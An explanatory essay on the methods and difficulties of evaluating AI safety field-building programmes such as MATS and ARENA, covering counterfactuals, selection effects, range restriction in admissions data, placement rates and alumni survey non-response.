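# Process and impact evaluation of AI safety programmes and field-building: methods and difficulties

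## What AI safety programmes are, and what process and impact evaluations ask

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some of the field's funding goes to field-building rather than directly to research or policy work. Field-building is work intended to increase the people, skills, institutions and connections in the field. Field-building programmes recruit people, train them and introduce them to each other and to employers, in the hope that they will go on to do useful work. Evaluating such a programme means finding out whether its organisers ran it as they intended and whether it led to changes that would not have happened anyway.

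Research fellowships are one of several kinds of AI safety programme. Fellows work under an experienced researcher for a few months. MATS is one of the largest, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. According to its *Summer 2026* page for applicants, fellows do 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Those who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. From autumn 2026, MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, with a stipend of $5,000 a month in addition to housing, meals and a computing budget.

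Engineering bootcamps are shorter and follow a set curriculum. ARENA brings 25 to 30 people to London for about five weeks of lectures and pair programming on how to train, inspect and test AI models. ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps with a technical track and a governance and strategy track. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's take people at an earlier stage and teach the field's main arguments and problems, largely online. University groups run reading groups and retreats for students. Governments also run research schemes, giving grants for safety research or employing researchers themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), employs researchers, and MATS lists it among the groups its fellows can join.

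Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya, a grantmaker on its capacity-building team, writes that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and has 11 staff, a third of the funder's grantmaking capacity for AI. The team funds work on global catastrophic risks, so not all of the money went to AI safety, though Asya describes the focus as mostly AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact and several university groups.

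The usual argument for spending on this scale is that someone who spends a month getting an equally talented friend into research for life adds a career of research, rather than the month they would have added by doing research themselves. Asya calls this the naive case, and notes that it depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of that calibre. It also assumes that the friend would not have taken up research anyway, and this assumption causes most of the difficulty in evaluating these programmes.

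That condition is hard to check in real careers. Adam, one of the people whose stories Asya collected, had believed since childhood that superintelligence would be dangerous. At Harvard he joined a student reading group on AI safety, and at one of its retreats he met a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and applied to MATS. He did the fellowship at Redwood and stayed on. The student group, the retreat and MATS could each count Adam as a success, and so could whoever first told him about superintelligence. Attribution is the problem of deciding how much of an outcome one programme caused.

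### The theory of change

Evaluators usually begin by writing down how a programme is supposed to work. A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from a programme's activities to its final goal, with the assumptions behind each step. (*Test and Learn*, British government guidance on trying out policies, has the term "causal pathway" for the chain itself.)

For a bootcamp, the activity might be five weeks of teaching. The output is trained people who can, say, build and run a test of whether a language model will help with a dangerous task. The outcome, a year or two later, is that some of them hold jobs in AI safety. The final goal is a lower risk from AI.

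Each step in that chain depends on an assumption. Teaching produces trained people only if the participants learn something they did not already know. Training leads to jobs only if people were kept out by a lack of skills rather than, for example, a shortage of vacancies. Those jobs lower risk only if the work is good and somebody who builds or regulates AI systems acts on it. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2025), an earlier edition of the British government's handbook on evaluation, recommended working through the theory of change while a policy is still being designed, partly because doing so shows where evidence is limited.

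Nobody can observe the last step in time to use the result. Suppose that a programme lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe over the next thirty years from 10% to 9.9%. That would be an enormous achievement for a bootcamp, but it would change the outcome in only one of a thousand possible histories, and evaluators can observe only one history, and only after thirty years. If no catastrophe occurs, most likely none would have occurred without the programme either, and if one does occur, the programme may still have been worth its cost.

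Public funders of science face a milder form of the same problem. DSIT's evaluation strategy (2025) lists three difficulties in measuring the impact of science and technology spending. Funders pick the most promising proposals, and often only a few, so there is little to compare them with. Benefits can take years or decades to appear. Research also builds on other research, which makes it hard to attribute a breakthrough to one source of funding. AI safety programmes have all three problems, and the added difficulty that their final goal is for something not to happen.

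Because evaluators cannot observe the goal itself, they use proxy outcomes that they can measure soon, such as a job or a published paper. Almost every number that AI safety programmes publish about themselves measures a proxy or something even earlier in the causal chain. Even an accurately measured proxy can mislead if the assumption connecting it to the goal is false.

### What each kind of evaluation asks

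HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026) sorts evaluations by the questions they answer. A process evaluation asks whether the organisers are implementing the programme as intended, whether the design is working, and what is working more or less well and why. An impact evaluation asks what has changed, by how much, and how much of the change the programme caused. The Cabinet Office's evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030 adds further questions about impact: whom the programme affected, how the effects differed between groups and over time, and which effects were unintended. The *Magenta Book*'s third type, the value-for-money evaluation, compares the benefits with the costs, so it needs an estimate of impact first.

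For a bootcamp, process questions include whether the right people applied, whether they finished, and whether the lectures went too fast. An organiser can answer most of these within a week of the last class. The central impact question is how many participants are doing safety work but would not be without the bootcamp, and information about the lectures cannot answer it.

Process and impact evaluations of the same programme can give very different answers, as ARENA's eighth cohort, which finished in June 2026, shows. The 26 people who completed the programme rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, the teaching at 8.7 and the logistics at 9.4. By the end, six of them had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. But ARENA states in its impact report that all six had their offers before the programme began, so the five weeks in London did not lead to those jobs.

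The cohort may still have had an impact. The course may have made the six better at their new jobs, and 14 others were applying for roles or already going through a hiring process. ARENA attributes two of those hiring processes directly to the participants' time on the programme and calls them "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had an offer yet. On the evidence available at the end of June, the programme had excellent delivery scores but no completed placement that it could take credit for. Whether that changes depends on what happened to the other 20 people afterwards.

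A programme can succeed for a reason its organisers did not have in mind. ARENA aims to teach technical skills, and participants estimated that they would have needed about 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone. One participant, however, wrote that the main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". In an earlier cohort, the fourth, the gain participants named most often was meeting like-minded peers. If the participant who valued structure and motivation is typical, the timetable and the other people in the room matter more than the quality of the exercises, and an organiser who moved the same exercises online would lose most of the benefit without understanding why.

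*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former ARENA participant and teaching assistant who is now a research manager at MATS, argues that the programme works mainly as a signal to other programmes that its participants are good. As evidence, the post says that many participants had done AI safety research before they arrived. It adds that at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week compressed version of ARENA, went on to elite fellowships, so the extra weeks may add little.

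A member of ARENA's staff replied that neither fact shows much. People who do well after a short version of the curriculum might do so because the curriculum helps.

When pressed, the critic argued instead that the four ARBOx graduates had a very good chance of reaching those fellowships even without ARBOx, because all of these programmes look for the same qualities in applicants. If a programme's credential helps someone get a position, the programme has affected their career, although a cheap exam might have had the same effect. If they would have got the position anyway, as the critic now suggested, the programme has had no effect on their career. The list of successful alumni would be the same in both cases. In a second comment, the staff member mentioned an unpublished look at applicants on the margin of admission, in which attendance did appear to have an effect, but conceded that signalling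 could explain it.

### The counterfactual

To tell the two stories apart, an evaluator needs the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or the same field without the programme. Nobody can observe this, because the same person can't both attend ARENA and not attend it.

The obvious substitute is to look at people who did not take part. The trouble with this is easiest to see in symbols. Let Y1 be a person's outcome with the programme and Y0 the same person's outcome without it, where the outcome is 1 if the person is working in AI safety two years later and 0 if not. Let D be 1 for participants and 0 for everyone in the comparison group. Writing E for an average, the evaluator can observe E[Y1 | D=1], the share of participants who enter the field, and E[Y0 | D=0], the share of non-participants who do. Add and subtract E[Y0 | D=1], the share of participants who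 would have entered without the programme, and the gap between the groups splits in two:

E[Y1 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=0] = (E[Y1 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=1]) + (E[Y0 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=0])

or, in words:

observed difference = effect on participants + selection effect

The selection effect is the difference in outcomes that would have existed between participants and the comparison group even if the programme had never run. It arises because a programme admits people who would have done well anyway.

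A hypothetical fellowship has 100 fellows, and two years later 80 of them work in AI safety. Without the fellowship, 65 of the same 100 would have done so, so the effect on participants is 80 − 65 = 15 people. The organisers can truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate, but a funder who reads it as 80 people added overestimates the effect by a factor of more than five.

Now suppose the organisers look up 100 rejected applicants and find that 30 of them entered the field. The observed difference is 80 − 30 = 50, which is closer to the true effect of 15 than 80 is, but still more than three times too high. The other 35 (65 − 30) comes from selection, because the fellows were stronger candidates from the start and 65 of them would have entered the field without the programme.

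In AI safety, the selection effect comes from deliberate admissions choices. ARENA's two main criteria for choosing participants are technical aptitude and how likely a person is to pursue AI safety as opposed to general AI development. The second criterion comes close to selecting directly on Y0. This is sensible for a bootcamp, but it tends to make participants compare favourably with people who don't get in, even if the programme has no effect. The bias can run the other way if a programme recruits able people who have never considered the field and the evaluator compares them with enthusiasts who were already planning to enter it.

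Nobody can count the 65 directly, and the result depends heavily on it. The effect would be 10 people if the true number were 70 and 20 if it were 60, so an error of five people in the counterfactual changes the answer by a third. MATS reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is a real counterpart to the invented 80, but it comes with no estimate of how many alumni would be doing this work without the programme.

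The correct figure of 15 is a net number. The fellowship might have drawn in 20 people who would have stayed out of the field and put off 5 who would have joined. The figure also depends on when the count is made. Some of the 15 might have entered the field a year later on their own, in which case the fellowship only sped up their entry, and a count after five years would be lower. Speeding up entry is a declared aim of both MATS and ARENA, so this may not disappoint them, but an extra year of someone's work in the field is worth less than a whole career. And 15 more fellows in jobs means 15 more people in the field only if nobody equally good would have filled those jobs. Fellows can tell an evaluator little about this question of replaceability.

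Evaluators have several imperfect ways to estimate the difference a programme made. Delivery records show who came and what they learned. Surveys ask alumni, or people already established in the field, what they would have done otherwise. Employers know who else they might have hired. A lottery among applicants creates a fair comparison group, and applicants who narrowly missed admission provide an approximate one. Where there is no comparison group, an evaluator can test each link in the theory of change separately. Funders combine the available evidence in cost-effectiveness models, whose results often depend heavily on a guess about the counterfactual.

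## Process evaluation: selection, delivery and the value of each part

A programme's staff are well placed to study how it runs, because they read the applications, organise the teaching and see the participants every day. *Process evaluation of complex interventions* (Moore, Audrey and colleagues, 2015) explains how to turn such observations into a proper evaluation. Moore and colleagues wrote this guidance for the UK's Medical Research Council with public health schemes in mind, but they consider it relevant to education too. It covers any scheme with several interacting parts, so it applies to a research fellowship, which combines a mentor, a stipend, a desk and a set of colleagues.

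### What a process evaluation measures

Reach is whether the intended audience comes into contact with the programme. For a fellowship, evaluators can assess this by looking at who applies and who gets in. Earlier cohorts of ARENA, the London bootcamp, leaned towards mid-career software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. In the cohort of May and June 2026, ARENA counted one software engineer among its 26 participants, and eight people who already worked in AI safety or came from a fellowship. Participants liked the mix, but an evaluator who thought the aim was to bring new people into the field would count those eight places as a failure of reach.

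Dose is how much of a programme participants receive. In the MATS programme of winter 2023–24, the median fellow had two hours of contact a week with a mentor and attended four of the seven discussions on AI safety strategy. Mean contact with a mentor was three hours a week, so some fellows had far more than the rest.

Fidelity is whether staff delivered the programme as planned. Averages can hide failures to do so. One fellow that winter wrote that their mentor knew what the project was "at a high level" and otherwise did not get involved. Some participants in ARENA's week on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) reported getting only about halfway through the material. An evaluator would need to know this if the programme later turned out to have no effect, because they could not judge the curriculum by participants who had not finished it.

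Staff nearly always adapt a programme to their circumstances, and the evaluator has to decide whether each change preserves the programme's purpose. Replacing a mentor's weekly call with daily written comments probably does, but having the mentor only assign a topic and attend the final talk does not.

Context is anything outside the programme that helps or hinders it. For a fellowship, this includes visa rules, the number of vacancies at safety organisations, competition from similar programmes and the weather. For example, ARENA's 2026 cohort slept badly because London had a series of heatwaves and their rooms had no air conditioning.

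Evaluators also study how participants respond to a programme and how it changes them. Moore and colleagues give the example of a Welsh scheme in which health professionals referred patients to exercise classes at leisure centres. The designers expected staff to motivate patients through goal-setting and a particular style of interviewing, but recordings of consultations showed that staff did both poorly. When evaluators interviewed patients, they described getting support from each other instead. The evaluators analysed these interviews before they knew the results of the accompanying trial, which found that physical activity had risen and that a change in motivation explained the rise. Without the process evaluation, readers of the trial would probably have credited the staff's interviewing.

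AI safety programmes generally have only a process evaluation, which they run themselves. Moore and colleagues warn that people who develop or deliver a programme have an interest in portraying it positively, so evaluators should be close enough to see problems and independent enough to report them. They also advise evaluators not to help fix a programme while testing whether it works. MATS and ARENA, by contrast, change something after almost every cohort. This is a good way to improve a young programme, and the guidance allows it at the pilot stage. But it means that an average over several cohorts combines different versions of the programme and does not describe any one of them.

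### How programmes study their own delivery

MATS's winter 2023–24 programme had 63 fellows and about 20 mentors. Staff surveyed the fellows at the start and end of the ten weeks and asked mentors to assess them halfway through. Fellows rated themselves out of 10 on technical skill, knowledge of the field, research judgement and their understanding of how their work might reduce risk. Their average ratings rose by 1.25 to 1.93 points. Alumni graded the fellows' research plans, giving a median mark of 76 out of 100, and the audience at a closing symposium graded their talks.

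Staff put the most effort into measuring research management, in which a staff member meets regularly with each fellow and reports problems to the mentor. They asked fellows what size of grant they would have valued as much as these meetings, and the median answer was $1,000. They also asked fellows whether the mentor could and would have given the same help, and 7% thought the mentor would probably have done it better.

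These questions get closer to the counterfactual than a satisfaction score does, but the answers are guesses and are hard to reconcile. The median fellow estimated that research management helped them accomplish 10% more and gave them ten more productive hours over the ten weeks. Ten hours is 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks. Better choices about what to work on might explain some of this fourfold gap, but probably not all of it.

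MATS based several decisions on surveys like these. More than half of the fellows wanted fewer strategy discussions, so MATS planned to make them opt-in. It also planned to hire three or four more research managers. Before the winter programme, it had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour because many alumni said they would have come for less. The saving paid for about 18 extra fellows. MATS recognised that a survey of alumni can't include anyone who stayed away because the pay was too low.

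MATS also studied the four-month extension that 36 of its fellows took up from April 2024. Near the end, 16 fellows answered a survey about their career plans and how sure they were of them. Eighteen took part in a second survey and interviews about five months after the extension finished. Nearly half of the cohort had worked remotely, but most answers to the first survey came from people at the London office. Isolation was one of the complaints, and remote fellows were probably the most likely to feel it, so it may have been more widespread than the responses suggest.

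The interviews revealed problems that ratings would not have shown. Junior fellows with little experience of working with managers were unsure how to make the most of a research manager. In one case, new fellows were extending a former fellow's work, but nobody had introduced them to that fellow, and MATS reckons they lost several weeks as a result.

Three of the 18 were unemployed, and MATS treated this partly as a failure of its arrangements for fellows leaving the programme. It is considering career coaching and project milestones timed to conference deadlines. Coaching may help a fellow compete for a job, but it does not create vacancies, and MATS also reports that there are fewer safety jobs than researchers who want them.

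ARENA collects feedback more often. It surveys participants before the programme starts and on the last day, and they also fill in a two-minute form at the end of each day. An algorithm uses the daily answers to choose programming partners. Around ten of the 26 participants in 2026 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast. ARENA is planning afternoon drop-in sessions on the hardest days and bookable time with teaching assistants. It also plans to find air-conditioned housing closer to the office, as participants had a 40-minute commute.

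### How MATS chooses its fellows

Selection should be evaluated separately, because the results of a programme that admits one applicant in twenty may be due more to its admissions than to its teaching. MATS (2026) examines selection in 31 unsigned statistical analyses dated 10 May. The technical notes mention CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did some of the work. The numbers are useful, but they contain inconsistencies that a careful reviewer would have caught.

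About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. A language model screened out weak applications and scored the rest against a rubric. For the empirical research track, the largest, it combined marks for research, technical and soft skills into one score, and roughly the top 600 went forward to the mentors. The mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

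MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a programming test first with who got in, and then with how mentors rated those who did. The test comes from CodeSignal, a company that sells such tests to employers. The analysis covers the three cohorts before summer 2026, because the newest fellows had no mentor ratings yet.

The first comparison uses the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. In the three cohorts, the coding test had AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78.

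Part of this success is circular, because reviewers could see the scores when they chose. The same problem affects the composite score. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all applicants to the empirical track but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is inflated because mentors could not pick people whom the composite score had already ruled out.

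For the second comparison, the author correlated test scores with mentors' ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rank fellows identically, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, based on 57 to 71 fellows per cohort. The author concludes that the test does not predict performance and advises MATS to drop it or give it less weight.

### Range restriction

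That conclusion is too strong for the data. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, who tend to have high scores, and a correlation weakens when a sample covers only part of a variable's range, an effect called range restriction. A coding test may distinguish people who can program from people who can't, but be of little use for comparing people who can all program. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had full marks on the CodeSignal test, compared with 15% of applicants, and the test could not rank those fellows against each other.

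The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let r be the correlation between test score and later performance among all applicants. Let k be the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. If the programme admits people on the test alone and the relationship is a straight line, then

correlation among those admitted = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

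With r = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the correlation among those admitted is 0.21. In a cohort of 70, chance alone can move an estimate by more than 0.2 in either direction, so a test with a real correlation of 0.4 could easily show no correlation among those admitted.

MATS does not admit people on the coding test alone, which makes the problem worse. An applicant with a mediocre score gets in only by being strong in some other way, such as having published good research. Fellows with low scores are therefore unusually strong in other ways, which hides any disadvantage from their weaker programming.

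Suppose later performance has a correlation of 0.2 with the coding test and 0.5 with everything else reviewers look at, and that the test is unrelated to those other factors among applicants. Suppose also that reviewers admit the top tenth and give the test enough weight that it predicts admission with an AUC of about 0.7, as at MATS. If the scores follow normal distributions, the correlation between test and performance among those admitted drops to about 0.03. A modestly useful test would then give results much like those MATS found.

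On the same assumptions, a very useful test, with a correlation of 0.4 among applicants, would still have a correlation of about 0.25 among fellows. Three cohorts with nearly 200 rated fellows between them would probably have been enough to detect that. So the evidence counts against a strong relationship, but a weak one is still possible.

MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* does apply this reasoning to a different test, a five-hour engineering exercise for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. Among 87 applicants who had taken the exercise, composite scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with results. It warns that all 87 had already cleared several hurdles and that the correlation for the whole population would probably be higher. The same caution applies to the coding test.

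MATS should probably stop using small differences near the top of the coding test to choose between applicants. Ratings of successful applicants can't show whether it should also stop using the test to turn away people who can't program. The author recommends using the composite score in this second way, as a minimum that applicants have to reach.

### What the mentors' ratings measure

Another headline claim is that application data explain "at most ~25%" of the variation in mentors' ratings, which the author takes to mean that selection is "fundamentally noisy". But the figures given beside it for the three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%, so two exceed the stated maximum, one of them by a wide margin. The detailed version, MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, has the same contradiction. It also gives sample sizes of 57 and 67 for the first two cohorts, while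 the summary in MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 and 58.

The headline may still be roughly right. A regression with seven or more inputs and 67 people will appear to explain about 10% of the variation even if the inputs are random numbers, so the true figure for the cohort with the 34% result is probably lower. However, range restriction lowers the measured figure, because the data again cover only admitted fellows. The application forms might predict a good deal about the 2,000 or so people who did not get an offer.

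These comparisons all depend on mentors' ratings being a good measure of performance. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* calculates the weighted average of the four scores that captures the most variation between fellows. This average would capture about 25% of the variation if the four scores were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. In the four cohorts it captured between 60% and 69%.

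The author attributes this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every judgement about them. A mentor who likes a fellow's work may also rate their commitment higher. The data can't establish this, because good researchers might actually be better in all four respects. Having a second person rate the same fellows without knowing the mentor's view would help distinguish the two explanations.

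In either case, MATS's four ratings are closer to one measurement than to four. The author found no sizeable positive correlation between the coding test and any of the ratings, but checking all four was not much more informative than checking one. The domain skill rating in particular may be a weak measure of programming ability.

Mentors' standards may also shift. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and the author infers that changes to selection made no visible difference to quality. But if mentors judge fellows against others they have met recently, the average would stay near 7 even if every cohort were better than the last.

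### Which parts made the difference

Organisers most want a process evaluation to show which parts of a programme are worth keeping. ARENA's 2026 surveys measured the value of each taught week in three ways.

| Week | Named it as favourite (of 26) | Self-rated skill, before and after (of 10) | Estimated time to learn it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5 | 5.7, 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
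| Interpretability | 9 | 3.7, 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 3.0, 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| Testing language models | 1 | 3.7, 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The week on testing language models had the largest rise in self-rated skill, but it was the favourite of only one participant, and people thought it was the week they could most easily have learned alone. An organiser who had to shorten one week would choose this one based on either of the last two measures, but not based on the skill ratings.

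The skill ratings are also less reliable than they appear. ARENA asked participants at the end whether they had judged themselves accurately at the start. Most thought they had, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, which makes their improvement look bigger than it was. ARENA already sets applicants a coding test, and a similar practical task on the first and last days would measure skill directly.

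Even a perfect measure of skill would not show which week of a programme helped participants get a job or do it well. Someone who later works testing models may have got the job because of the week they enjoyed least, or because of a conversation at lunch. MATS asks alumni later, which adds hindsight but still relies on their opinion of what helped them.

Records of who used which service are also not enough to establish how much each service helped. Most MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 saw the community manager, who helps with conflicts and stress, only once, while a few went often. If the frequent visitors had worse careers afterwards, the most likely reason would be that people in difficulty seek help, and the service might still have helped them a lot. Every fellow had a mentor, so there was no group without one to compare them with.

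Delivery data show which parts of a programme people used and valued, but not which parts caused later outcomes. To test the effect of research managers, for example, MATS could assign them to a randomly chosen half of its streams and see whether fellows in those streams finish more research than fellows in the others.

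## Alumni surveys and placement rates

Programme organisers find out what alumni went on to do by surveying them, looking them up on LinkedIn, or both. They usually publish the result as a placement rate, the share of alumni who now work in AI safety. This rate is often their main evidence that the programme works.

A placement rate does not show how many alumni would have entered the field without the programme, and many published rates do not reliably show even how many alumni work in the field.

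### What programmes publish

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety checked the public claims of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published any comparison group, and those that discussed the counterfactual relied on participants' self-reports. None had specified its outcome measures before running a cohort, which lets organisers choose whichever definition of success gives the best number. Two programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

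The audit covered only public information, and some programmes have more, such as ARENA's unpublished look at applicants on the margin of admission. But applicants and small donors have to rely on the public figures, which are hard to use. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, tells potential applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. At the time of the audit, neither had published an impact report explaining its figure. BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates.

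Ranking these programmes by placement rate would be a mistake, because a fellowship that picks a dozen or so experienced researchers should have a higher rate than an introductory course, even if the course changes more careers.

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, including the least favourable estimate. The assessors warned that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so those who suddenly become much more active after attending might have done so without it.

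A member of MATS's staff suggested that the camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes have less reason to do so. This is probably right. A programme that can raise millions of dollars by reporting only a percentage has little reason to spend staff time checking whether that percentage is meaningful, so funders could get more evidence by asking for it.

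### Looking people up

An older analysis by BlueDot Impact is much more informative than its current claim, because it covers everyone who took the course and includes a baseline. Staff used the application forms of 342 people on its 2022 AI alignment course to estimate how many were working on AI safety when they were accepted. The answer was 18, or 5%. They later searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent a survey in January 2024. By then 123 were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105. (BlueDot gives the new share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.)

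Looking alumni up online avoids much of the problem of survey non-response, but it introduces other errors. Someone with no public profile will tend to be counted as having left the field, and staff have to judge from a job title or a blog post whether a person's work is motivated by safety. It would be worth having two people, at least one of them from outside the organisation, classify the same profiles separately to see how often they disagree.

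The baseline removes 18 people whom the course didn't bring into the field. Crediting the course with the other 105 assumes that none of them would have moved into AI safety in those two years without it. But people who sign up for a course on AI alignment are already interested in it, and the field was growing fast. If a fifth of the 324 who started outside the field (about 65 people) would have joined it anyway, the course accounts for only about 40 of the 105. BlueDot's data are equally consistent with an effect of 40 people, 90 or none.

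Researchers can also use public profiles to follow people across programmes. One researcher manually reviewed 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which works on AI policy. About 80% were still in AI safety. However, the researcher had no formal definition of working in AI safety, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and described the results as a rough guide. The dataset also included current fellows, and counting them as placed would inflate the rate.

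The counts of fellowships are more reliable. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, although these nine programmes are meant to lead straight to a job. Fellows at ERA, in Cambridge, were more likely to go on to another fellowship (20.2%) than to have come from one (9.5%), while the reverse was true at MATS (6.9% and 15.1%).

A second fellowship may be good for someone who needs six months of training rather than three, but it can lead to the same person being counted as a placement more than once. If 80% of the 647 alumni are in the field, that is 518 people. If the 139 who did more than one fellowship are in the field at the same rate, and every fellowship counts all of its own alumni, the fellowships together could report at least 629 placements. A funder who added up their reports would overestimate the number of people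 in the field by more than 100.

Evaluators also have to decide which jobs should count. The same researcher estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked outside the safety teams at companies building the most advanced AI systems. Some people in the field think that such work increases the risk the fellowships are meant to reduce. At worst, a placement rate counts these fellows as neutral, like someone who went into banking.

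### The MATS alumni survey of 2024

MATS has published the most detailed alumni survey of any of these programmes. In the first half of 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies that these four programmes had about 157 alumni.

Of the MATS alumni who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems behave as intended. This includes 49% who were working or interning on alignment or on the related problem of controlling AI systems, and 29% who were researching alignment independently. Independent researchers may do excellent work, but they may also be living on a short grant while they look for a job. One alumnus wrote that they had been applying for safety positions for years and were starting to doubt that they would make a difference. The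 placement rate among respondents is therefore between 49% and 78%, depending on how many of the independent researchers are counted as placed.

In a survey of MATS alumni, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had not contributed to their progress, but this is weak evidence of impact, because a programme can contribute to a job application that would have succeeded without it. When asked how MATS had helped, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned having something impressive to show employers.

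Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field discusses its work, and 45% had written one. Seventy-eight per cent said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without MATS. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said that it had made the work much better.

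MATS alumni rated their peers above every other part of the programme. Eighty-two per cent said peers were the most valuable part or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Sixty-three per cent had met a research collaborator, but 15% had made none of the types of connection the survey asked about. The mentors who helped least were generally inexperienced or had very little time.

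MATS also asked about negative effects, which few programmes do publicly. One person felt they would have improved more as an engineer in their old job. Another came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved, though they did not attribute this to MATS alone. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that going into it was a good thing. This third person would count as a success in a placement rate, and probably as a counterfactual one.

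### Alumni who don't answer

MATS received no survey response from 54% of its alumni. People who work in AI safety are more likely to fill in a survey about their career in the field, so the alumni who didn't respond are probably doing less well, on average, than those who did.

It is possible to say exactly how much this could matter. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who are in the field, and q the share of non-respondents who are. Then

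true share = rp + (1 − r)q

In the survey, 46% of alumni responded, and 78% of those respondents are in the field. The share among the other 54% is unknown. If none of them are in the field, the true share for all alumni is 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If all of them are, it is 36% + 54%, or about 90%.

| Share of non-respondents in the field | True share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 20% | 47% |
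| 40% | 57% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 78% (same as respondents) | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

The extremes are very unlikely, but the survey does not rule out 57%. A conventional margin of error would be misleading here because it assumes that the respondents are a random sample of alumni. For 72 people, it is about 10 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 68% to 88%. The gap between the lowest and highest possible values is always 1 − r, however many alumni there are, so a survey of 1,000 people with a response rate of 46% has the same problem.

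There is a hint in MATS's report that people who are harder to reach have different careers. The published statistics put 1.4% of respondents, which is one person, in work on AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful. In a later correction, MATS listed three such alumni from the cohorts it surveyed. Two of them had not completed the survey until September 2024, too late for the statistics. Including them would raise the figure to three out of 74, or 4%. That is far too few people to prove anything, but researchers often treat late respondents as a guide to people who never respond, and in this case it would be sensible to worry. (The categories are blurry too, as one of the three described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".)

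ML4Good was not in the audit but responded to it by publishing an impact assessment previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the alumni survey's response rate, an attempt to extrapolate from respondents to non-respondents, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it sent the survey, but not before the cohorts took place. It had no comparison group but said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

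Extrapolating to non-respondents is better than ignoring them, though any extrapolation means assuming a value for q. Assuming that non-respondents are half as likely as respondents to be in the field may be reasonable, but a programme should also show how much the answer changes under other assumptions, as in the table above.

A better approach is to estimate q, the share of non-respondents working in the field, from a random sample. MATS could pick 20 of its 85 or so non-respondents at random and try hard to get answers from them, with phone calls, messages from their old mentors and perhaps a $50 payment. If ten were in the field, the estimate for all alumni would be 36% + 0.54 × 50%, or 63%, give or take about 11 points. MATS would learn more from these 20 people than from another 20 who volunteered. Staff could also look up the current jobs of all 85 in an afternoon or two.

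### What alumni think would have happened

Organisers can't tell from LinkedIn what someone would have done without a programme, so they ask alumni. The answers are useful, but they are opinions about a hypothetical. Alumni may overrate the programme's effect because they are grateful or know it needs good results to get funding. They may also underrate it if they now believe they would have had the same career anyway.

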